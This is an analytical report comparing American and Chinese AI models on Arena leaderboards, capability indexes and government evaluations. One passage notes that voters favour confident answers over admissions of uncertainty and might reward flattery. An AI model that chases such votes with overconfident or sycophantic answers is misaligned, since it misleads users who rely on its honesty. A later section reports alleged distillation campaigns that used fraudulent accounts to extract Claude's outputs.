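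Three weeks later, Arena's German leaderboard looked very different. Google led with 1,507 ±28 points, and the top nine models were all American. The tenth had 1,448, so the top American model led the top Chinese one by at least 59 points. But the margins of error are too wide to show that French and German prompts favour different countries' models.

The evidence on difficulty is better. In November 2025, LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking as of 1 December 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 trailed xAI's Grok 4.1 by 5 points on general prompts (1,460 to 1,465) but led by 105 points on expert prompts (1,545 to 1,440).

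Expert prompts didn't favour American or Chinese companies as a group. On average, Anthropic's models scored 22 points higher on these prompts and Alibaba's 14 points higher, while DeepSeek's scored 2 points lower, OpenAI's 3 and Google's 15. Whether a model reasons before answering made more difference. Models that do had a median gain of 15 points, while the others had a median loss of 9.

However, the country gap depends only on the best model from each side, and the best American model was ahead on expert prompts. The best Chinese expert score in December was probably no higher than 1,528, because no Chinese model scored more than 64 points above its general score on expert prompts, and the top Chinese general score was still only 1,464 three months later. The American lead on expert prompts was therefore probably at least 17 points, and it may have been much larger.

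### Does preference track correctness?

*Search Arena* (2025) tested whether users' votes match expert judgement. It collected more than 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web, and three experts then judged a sample of 100 head-to-head comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because users know what they wanted from the answer and an expert has to guess.

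*Feedback Forensics* looks at which traits win votes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) uses an AI model to label which of two answers shows more of a trait, then measures how strongly the trait goes with winning. Zero means no association. These are some of its results for Arena votes:

| The answer … | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
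| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |

Voters reward correctness, but less consistently than formatting or length. They also tend to vote against answers that admit uncertainty, so a confident guess may beat an honest "I'm not sure". Voters may still care a lot about correctness despite its low figure, because it can't decide many votes if both answers are usually correct. As models make fewer mistakes, style is likely to decide more battles.

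Votes and tests agree fairly well across models of very different quality. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people compared ten models that AI agents had trained, and the resulting ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the models' progress on benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.10 for the mathematics competition AIME 2026 and −0.30 for another, HMMT. These figures are rough because they come from only ten models, but one model shows how votes and test scores can diverge. It had the best AIME score, but it reasoned at such length that it hit its limit in 8.6% of its answers, and the site then had to prompt it for a final answer. Voters saw only a short or forced reply, without the reasoning.

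### Style that the correction leaves in

In *RSI Arena*, voters chose the longer answer in 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. The AI Index's gap between the top American and Chinese models already includes a correction for length and formatting, so the remaining concern is whatever that correction misses.

French data give an idea of its size. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied votes on compar:IA, the French government's arena. Their full model estimates the effects of formatting, length and language together from 127,092 battles. The last column converts their results to Arena's scale:

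| Difference of one standard deviation in | Change in the odds of winning | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 27 points |
| Use of bold type | +11.0% | 18 points |
| Length | +8.3% | 14 points |

Arena's original style control adjusts for bold type and length but not vocabulary. The standard deviation describes the spread between individual pairs of answers, and two models' averages will usually differ by much less than that. If one country's top model were 0.2 standard deviations ahead in vocabulary variety, it would gain about 5 points. Even those points might be deserved, since precise technical terms also make vocabulary more varied.

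Adjusting a ranking for more aspects of style doesn't clearly make it more accurate. For 38 models, the unadjusted compar:IA ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, a drop well within the margin of error, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. The adjustments may remove some quality along with the style, as Li and colleagues warned.

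Zilinskas and colleagues also found that style matters less in longer conversations. In a statistical model that included only formatting, bold type raised the odds of winning by 30% after a single turn but by only 7% after several. Users decide whether to continue, so the length of the conversation may not be the cause. *VisionArena*, a study of votes on AI models that interpret images, found that style strongly influenced votes on open-ended requests such as captions and jokes. Two models tuned for style, Reka Flash from an American company and InternVL from a Chinese laboratory, did much better on these requests.

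Less is known about flattery. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan is also the only judge of the answer, so praise for a bad plan could easily win. Arena has noted that recent models seem more emotionally expressive, but a warm tone isn't the same as flattery. *Feedback Forensics* does not list flattery among the nine traits most strongly associated with winning, and none of these studies measures how many points it adds to a model's score.

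### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6

In the week ending 22 November 2026, two Anthropic models released nine months apart had the same score on the Text leaderboard. IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, at 1,503 ±9 and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 1,503 ±3. Allowing for both margins, Fable 5.2 should win between 49% and 51% of its battles with Opus 4.6.

The newer model is far stronger on difficult work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks it first of 74 models on an index of nine demanding tests. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks the older model, Opus 4.6, 37th of 240. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, Opus 4.6 scores 27% and the best model scores 100%.

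A drifting scale can't explain the tie. Arena fits both scores together, so moving the whole scale would move them equally, and equal scores mean that the two models should do equally well against any given opponent. The votes do come from different periods, because Opus 4.6 has been collecting them since February and Fable 5.2 only since November. An unusual set of prompts in November could have made Fable 5.2's score too low. But the other Anthropic models in the top ten, most of which have many more votes, show the same pattern:

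| Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 ±6 | 18,286 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ±4 | 45,315 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 ±9 | 5,216 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ±3 | 84,188 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,503 ±5 | 22,408 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ±4 | 64,074 |

All six are within 5 points of each other. On this measure, nine months of new models from Anthropic brought almost no improvement.

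The most likely reason is that most prompts are too easy to show a difference between the models. Both Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 can write a good letter to a landlord. On harder prompts, voters may not be able to tell which answer is right, especially if they asked because they didn't know it.

Another possible explanation is that Fable 5.2 wins more often on hard prompts and loses more often on easy ones. If it won 60% of battles on the 37% of prompts that Arena classes as hard, it would have to lose about 56% of the rest to win half overall. Slow answers could contribute to those losses. Artificial Analysis measured a 232-second wait before Fable 5.2 began its answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that compar:IA's designers expect waiting times to influence votes. Arena's voters may wait much less, though, since everyday prompts need less reasoning. The overall scores can't show which of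 these explanations is right.

### Has the Text leaderboard stopped separating the best models?

Stanford HAI calls a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer distinguish between models. Arena has no maximum score, but it can also fail to distinguish between models if voters see no difference in the models' answers.

The Text leaderboard has moved partly in this direction. In the November week, its top ten models spanned 26 points, so the first would be expected to win just 54% of battles with the tenth. On Arena's front-end coding list, where people ask the models to build web pages, the top ten spanned 81 points, which gives the first an expected win rate of 61% against the tenth. Fable 5.2 led the front-end list, and Opus 4.6 was not in its top ten. OpenAI had four models in the front-end top ten and none in the Text top ten.

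But voters on the Text leaderboard still distinguish between some leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 16 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, with a margin of error of about ±6. There is also no evidence that voters in general have become less discerning. In the 2024 data from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the stronger of two unchanged models won about two thirds of the decisive votes, with no trend over the year. The leaderboard still measures which answers people prefer in ordinary chat, but it has largely stopped reflecting improvements on difficult work.

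A small gap between the countries is therefore hard to interpret. A 39-point gap could mean that the American model is slightly better on every kind of prompt, or that it wins three in four battles on 22% of the prompts (a 191-point lead) and is level with the Chinese model on the rest.

Kimi K3, the top Chinese model in November, scored 15 points below both Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2. Those two models are far apart on difficult work, so Kimi K3 can't trail both by the same amount there. Kimi K3 may still be good at such work, since a chat score can fail to reflect a Chinese model's strengths as easily as an American one's. But the mismatch between Arena scores and performance on difficult work weakens Stanford HAI's statement that capability is "no longer a clear differentiator" between top models, to the extent that the statement rests on those scores.

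### The case for preference data

Votes have advantages over tests with fixed answers. Arena's voters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves, so they know what they were hoping for. Developers also have no answer key to look up in advance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of LMArena's 2025 data, notes that prompts almost never recur from one pair of models to another. Some do come back word for word, so the protection against memorisation is incomplete.

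Fixed tests also contain mistakes. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%. An Arena vote records which answer the voter preferred, even if the voter is wrong about the facts.

People's preferences are a large part of what matters in everyday use. Clear headings and a friendly tone can make a correct answer more useful, and *Worth the Wait?* makes the related point that whether influences like these count as a flaw depends on the leaderboard's purpose. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers could learn more from a 39-point gap than from a mathematics test if those customers resemble Arena's voters. It would do better to use the scores without style control, because its customers will see the answers at full length and with formatting.

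## Do other tests show the same gap?

On most other measures, the best American model leads the best Chinese one by more than it does on Arena's Text leaderboard. The results are hard to compare because the gap is sometimes measured in rating points and sometimes in percentage points or months. It tends to be small on short questions with published answers and larger on long tasks that developers haven't seen. There are exceptions, and in July 2026 a Chinese model took first place on one of Arena's leaderboards.

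### Web pages and agents on Arena

On Arena's web development leaderboard, a user describes a website or an app, two unnamed models build it, and she votes for the result she prefers. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* points out that, to win, a model has to produce something that looks appealing and works as the user intended. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, so a gap in points converts into an expected result as it does on the Text leaderboard.

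In the week ending 22 November 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,824 points and the best Chinese model with 1,751. The 73-point gap was almost twice the 39-point gap on the Text leaderboard. With a 73-point lead, the American model should win 60% of battles against the Chinese model, compared with 56% for a 39-point lead.

The gap had been both larger and smaller earlier in the year. On 9 January, Anthropic led Zhipu by 67 points on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026). By 12 February, two Anthropic models with few votes had moved to the top and the gap had reached 118 points (Arena, 2026). On Arena's lists, the gap was only 30 points on 5 June, but Claude Fable 5 had widened it to 61 by 19 June.

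| 2026 | Top American model | Top Chinese model | Gap | Expected result for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Anthropic model, 1,511 | Zhipu model, 1,444 | 67 | 60% |
| 12 February | Anthropic model, 1,567 | Zhipu model, 1,449 | 118 | 66% |
| 5 June | Claude Opus 4.7, 1,567 | Qwen3.7 Max, 1,537 | 30 | 54% |
| 19 June | Claude Fable 5, 1,654 | GLM-5.2, 1,593 | 61 | 59% |
| 22 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,824 | 1,751 | 73 | 60% |

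The two June rows come from a view that shows only the best models for their price. A better Chinese model could be missing from this view only if it cost at least as much as the first-place Claude model.

Both countries' top scores rose by more than 300 points between January and November. Unless Arena shifted the whole scale, November's best Chinese model would win about 80% of its battles with January's best American model. The top American score on the Text leaderboard rose by only 24 points between March and November.

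The Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on the web development leaderboard in July, when it was ninth on the Text leaderboard. China therefore led on one Arena leaderboard and the United States on another, although both used the same voting method. By November, Anthropic was ahead again in web development, even though Arena had added Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October.

Arena's Agent leaderboard covers long tasks with many steps. IT之家's digest for the week ending 22 November lists a "net improvement" of 27.4% for the best American model and 7.3% for the best Chinese model. These figures are gains minus losses, not the share of tasks completed, and the 20-percentage-point difference can't be converted into Arena points. In June, when the leaderboard was new, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was tenth, close to a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that doesn't reason before answering, according to an Arena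 post copied by Backlist (2026).

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index with a maximum of 100. It reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led version 5.0.1 of the index in November 2026 with 65 points. Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. The gap between the top American and Chinese models is less than 19 points if another Chinese model, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, scores higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

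The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, programming, science and general ability, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. Most of the tests have little in common with a chat:

- **AA-Briefcase** (15% of the total) gives a model up to 500 turns to work through the files of a simulated business project and produce finished documents.
- **FrontierCode 2.0** (15%) asks for changes to open-source software and gives no credit if the result fails any essential check.
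- **Terminal-Bench-Science** (15%) consists of scientific work that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- **AA-Omniscience** (15%) rewards correct answers and penalises wrong guesses. Arena's voters, in contrast, tend to prefer the more confident answer.

AI models judge part of this work. AA-Briefcase uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because a single judge might favour answers from its own model family. All three companies are American, so using all three would not protect a Chinese model if the judges all preferred American models' answers. The index is also mainly in English.

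Four months earlier, in July, the gap on this index was only 3 points. Kimi K3 scored 57 and ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points and places the top three models within three points of each other, so Claude Fable 5 had 60.

Artificial Analysis then made the index much harder, with two larger revisions in September and version 5.0 in October. In its September announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming". It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the best models had reached the limit of what it could measure. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives the model's results on several old tests and on their replacements:

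| Old test | Kimi K3 | Replacement | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 85.0% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 46.9% | HLE-Diamond | 26.9% |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 23.4% | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40.5% |

Kimi K3's total fell although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives it 44 points under one of the later versions, but applying the version 5 weights to its published results gives only about 28. That estimate is probably a little low, because two of the nine tests have results only for the model's low-effort setting.

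Scores from different versions therefore shouldn't be compared, so Raschka (2026) keeps each version's totals separate in a catalogue of model designs. The gap grew from 3 points to 19 for at least two reasons, the harder tests and the newer American models. Scores for both Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 under version 5 would show how much of the growth is due to the tests alone.

### How many months behind?

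Epoch AI measures the gap as a time delay, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model gets more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark, and it doesn't need a score on every one.

On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American model by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI calculates this delay for each day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model released by then. It treats scores within 1 point of each other as equal. The longest delay was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model that led the index in those three years was American.

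The delay calculated this way grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops suddenly. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. The best Chinese models scored about 145 points on the index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

A shorter delay doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. In December 2025, the 9-point gap between the countries had corresponded to a delay of at least eight months. The comparisons are not identical, but nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. If both results are right, the best American models were improving about twice as fast in early 2026 as before, so the delay could have halved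 without the gap in ability narrowing much.

The choice of index also changes the delay. A blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated how far Kimi K3 was behind when it came out:

| Index | Estimated delay | When the trend lines cross |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | late 2027 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | never |

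The second estimate uses a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from the first available results. These included FrontierMath, on which Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The Artificial Analysis index had no comparable mathematics test and gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and programming, where Kimi K3 was strong. Similarly, the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose included 24 tests of agent tasks or vision but, in scaling01's view, no serious test of mathematics. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

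Both trend lines are simple extrapolations, so the forecasts deserve less weight than the estimates of the current delay. The forecasts do show that the same releases can suggest either that a country is catching up or that it is staying about as far behind.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The estimates differ even more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, put it 2.2 months behind the first closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The US government put it about eight months behind.

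That figure comes from CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI ran the model on rented computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To rule out errors in its set-up, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. It then compared the model with American ones on nine tests in five areas. The table shows the share of tasks solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro and by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison:

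| Test | Area | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
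| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

Three tests account for most of the American lead. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is CAISI's own test and is not public. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI also compiled the hacking test from challenges on a university's training platform.

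DeepSeek's technical report doesn't cover these three tests. On the benchmarks it does cover, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Critics objected to CAISI's choice of tests. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) mentions a popular discussion thread that called the evaluation "a hit piece". CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not choose them for their results. Committing in advance rules out picking tests after seeing the scores, but the tests could still happen to suit American models.

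CAISI's overall result also depends on how it weights the tests. It gives each of the five areas the same weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so the three tests with large gaps carry half of the weight among these nine. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks, and outsiders can't repeat the private tests. Both sources may be biased, since CAISI is part of the U.S. government and DeepSeek has a model to promote.

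Independent evidence supports CAISI on one point. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. It finds that open models trail by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on the public ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when the Arena gap was also close to its minimum.

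CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May 2026, less than three weeks after the AI Index reported that the gap had effectively closed. CAISI describes an American lead of roughly eight months as typical, although the headline of The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the lead is growing. An earlier government evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had found DeepSeek's models behind in cost as well as performance, but in the May evaluation V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

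### Where the 450-point gap comes from

*US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a chart from tomwong001, shows a gap more than ten times as large as Arena's. The American line reaches about 1,250 points by mid-2026, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the top Chinese model, has about 800. The chart almost certainly shows CAISI's results, not Arena's, because its figures match CAISI's scores of 1,260 ±28 for GPT-5.5 and 800 ±28 for V4 Pro.

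CAISI calls its scores "IRT-Estimated Elo", but the models it tests never compete with each other. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with a task in place of the opponent. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

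The same difference in ability would produce a much smaller lead on Arena. Suppose voters always preferred a correct answer to a wrong one and called every other battle a tie. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 93% of the time and V4 Pro 50% of the time, half the battles would be ties because the models would both be right or both be wrong. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.5 would score 71%, which is a lead of about 160 Arena points.

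On easier tasks, even that lead would almost disappear. If V4 Pro solved 99% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 would solve about 99.9%, and its lead would be about 3 Arena points. So a 460-point gap on CAISI's scale is compatible with a small gap on Arena, where many prompts are easy for both models.

### Exams with fixed answers

On the best-known exams, the gap closed almost completely during 2024. Stanford HAI gives these differences between the best American and Chinese models, in percentage points, in the 2025 edition of the AI Index:

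| Test | Content | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Chinese models clearly improved, but these tests also have a maximum score. Once the best American model is close to it, the gap can only shrink, even if that model keeps getting better at harder problems. Artificial Analysis dropped MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, from its index in August 2025. It dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in January 2026.

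A newer benchmark, LiveBench, regularly adds new questions so that developers can't train on the answers. Its questions have objective answers, so it needs no human or AI judge. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, used LiveBench scores to put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026. A percentage makes more sense here than on Arena, because zero on LiveBench means a model got nothing right. But the 6% figure is still weak evidence of how the models compare on tasks that take hours.

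Some programming results from early 2026 show almost no gap. In a ranking on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software faults, Claude 4.5 Opus led with 76.8%. MiniMax M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 75.8%, slightly ahead of the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Willison noted that three more Chinese models were in the top ten.

### Why the gap is larger on long, hard tasks

These are the latest figures for each measure, with the Text leaderboard for comparison:

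| Measure | What it tests | How it is scored | Top American result | Top Chinese result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Text, November 2026 | Everyday chat | Votes | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 points |
| Arena web development, November 2026 | Websites and apps | Votes | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,824 | 1,751 | 73 points |
| Arena Agent, November 2026 | Long tasks in many steps | Net improvement | 27.4% | 7.3% | 20 percentage points |
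| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | Office work, programming, science, knowledge | Average of nine tests, out of 100 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 (best Moonshot model) | 19 points |
| LiveBench, June 2026 | Questions with objective answers | Correct answers | – | – | 6% |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Nine tests in five areas | Ability estimated from tasks solved | GPT-5.5, 1,260 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 800 | 460 points, or 8 months |
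| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Many benchmarks | Ability estimated from benchmark scores | Gemini 3 Pro, 154 | Qwen3-Max, 145 | 9 points, or at least 8 months |
| MMLU, end of 2024 | General knowledge | Correct answers | – | – | 0.3 percentage points |

The gaps in the last column are in different units, so a larger number doesn't always mean a larger lead. Within single sources, the gap varies by task in a fairly consistent way. Arena's gap is wider for websites than for chat, and CAISI's gaps are wider for hacking and software conversion than for mathematics exams.

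Part of the reason is that small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result:

| Steps in the task | More reliable model succeeds | Less reliable model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |

A voter who sees one short answer from each model would hardly notice the difference, but on a 50-step task the better model succeeds far more often. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they fail long tasks less often than this example implies. But a model that is better at repairing mistakes would gain a further advantage.

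Another explanation is that many long tasks are also new or private, so developers probably haven't trained on them. If Chinese companies rely more on public tests in training, their models will do worse on unfamiliar tests, however long the tasks are. CAISI's results don't show which explanation is right, because its widest gaps are on tests that are both hard and unlikely to have been in DeepSeek's training data.

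Kimi K3 is the main counter-example. Besides its first place in web development, it came first in July on AutomationBench-AA, a private test of office tasks that involve several business programs, with 53%. On AA-Briefcase, another private test with some of the longest tasks in the index, it scored 1,543 points, behind Claude Fable 5's 1,574 but ahead of every other model, including those from OpenAI and Google. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model needed nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

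## Can a leaderboard measure a country's AI capability?

Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview's score of 1,464 describes one model from ByteDance. Getting from that score to "China has nearly caught up with the United States in AI" takes five claims:

1. The best Chinese model on Arena is nearly as good as the best American one.
2. Each country's best model is on Arena.
3. One model is a fair sample of a country's developers.
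4. Those developers can build such models without relying on the other country's.
5. Good models are most of what makes a country capable in AI.

The first claim is true of everyday chat but much less so of long, difficult tasks. Evidence for or against the other claims has to come from sources other than Arena's votes.

### Models that aren't on Arena

Arena's public leaderboard leaves out models that only their developers or selected partners can use. In April 2026, the month the AI Index came out, Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In June, Anthropic wrote that copying from its models could help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

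American and Chinese companies both have unreleased models. Leaving these models off the leaderboard therefore hides part of an American lead only if American companies hold their models back for longer, or hold back stronger ones. No public record shows how long companies in either country wait before releasing a model.

The effect could be larger for some tasks than for others. On the Text leaderboard, the top American score rose by 24 points between March and November 2026, or about 3 points a month. If American companies waited three months longer than Chinese ones, that would hide about 9 points of the gap in everyday chat. On the web development leaderboard, the top American score rose by about 30 points a month, so the same delay would hide about 90 points. These are rough averages, since scores rise in jumps.

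### One model per country

A country with one excellent laboratory and a country with ten could have the same top score. Stanford HAI's scores for March 2026 allow a check on this, because they cover four companies from each side:

| Position within the country | American company | Chinese company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic, 1,503 | ByteDance, 1,464 | 39 |
| 2 | xAI, 1,495 | Zhipu, 1,454 | 41 |
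| 3 | Google, 1,494 | Alibaba, 1,449 | 45 |
| 4 | OpenAI, 1,481 | DeepSeek, 1,424 | 57 |

The American lead grows further down the list, but not by much. It may grow even less than the table shows, because Stanford HAI gives no March score for Moonshot or Tencent. Comparing one model per country doesn't distort the picture badly here, because each country had several developers at a similar level.

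The AI Index measures breadth by counting the "notable" models each country released, which in 2025 was 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Epoch AI picks these models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or were widely cited, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a complete count. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries.

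The number of notable models also isn't a guide to quality. Alibaba had 11 in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, but Anthropic had the higher-scoring model in March.

### Did Chinese developers learn from American models?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's replies to a large number of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one.

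Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a given answer. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide another model's training. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The alleged scale of distillation grew over the year. The June figures come from a letter to US senators, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The September figures come from Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

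| Anthropic's allegation | Companies | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Five campaigns, including Alibaba's and one linked to Moonshot | nearly 200 million, of which 151 million by Alibaba |

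Adding up the rows could count some exchanges twice. The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, so its totals may include exchanges from the earlier allegations.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, TechInformed reported. On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

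The Chinese government calls the accusations baseless and American sanctions threats "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by publication.

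Anthropic agrees that a company can legitimately distill its own models. It objects to the false accounts and to competitors copying what it spent money to develop. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute in a longer argument about how to distinguish fraud from normal industry practice.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other firms saw some of the same activity. Its February post doesn't include the underlying logs, so readers can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. The later statement by US agencies makes the attribution more credible, though the US government also has an interest in the dispute.

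Even if every allegation is true, nobody has shown how many Arena points distillation added. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, told DW that much of Kimi K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

The allegations also don't fit the headline number well. The February post doesn't mention ByteDance, whose model set the top Chinese score in March, and the 29 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June happened after Stanford HAI exported its data. The allegations are a better fit for the later months from July to November, when Alibaba and Moonshot had the top Chinese models. But Anthropic says the February campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and multi-step tasks, which should help a model more in web development than in everyday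 chat.

Voters choose between answers without regard to how the models were trained, so a 39-point gap in chat quality is the same size with or without distillation. But distillation does affect predictions about future progress. A developer that depends on it will have trouble passing the model it copies from, and will slow down if it loses access to that model. If distillation helped only a little, neither is likely.

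### Money, computing power and people

The AI Index contains several figures that bear on a country's capability more directly than a chat score does. Each of them has large gaps:

| Measure | United States | China | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | State funds, and what established companies spend from their own revenue |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | How large or successful the companies are |
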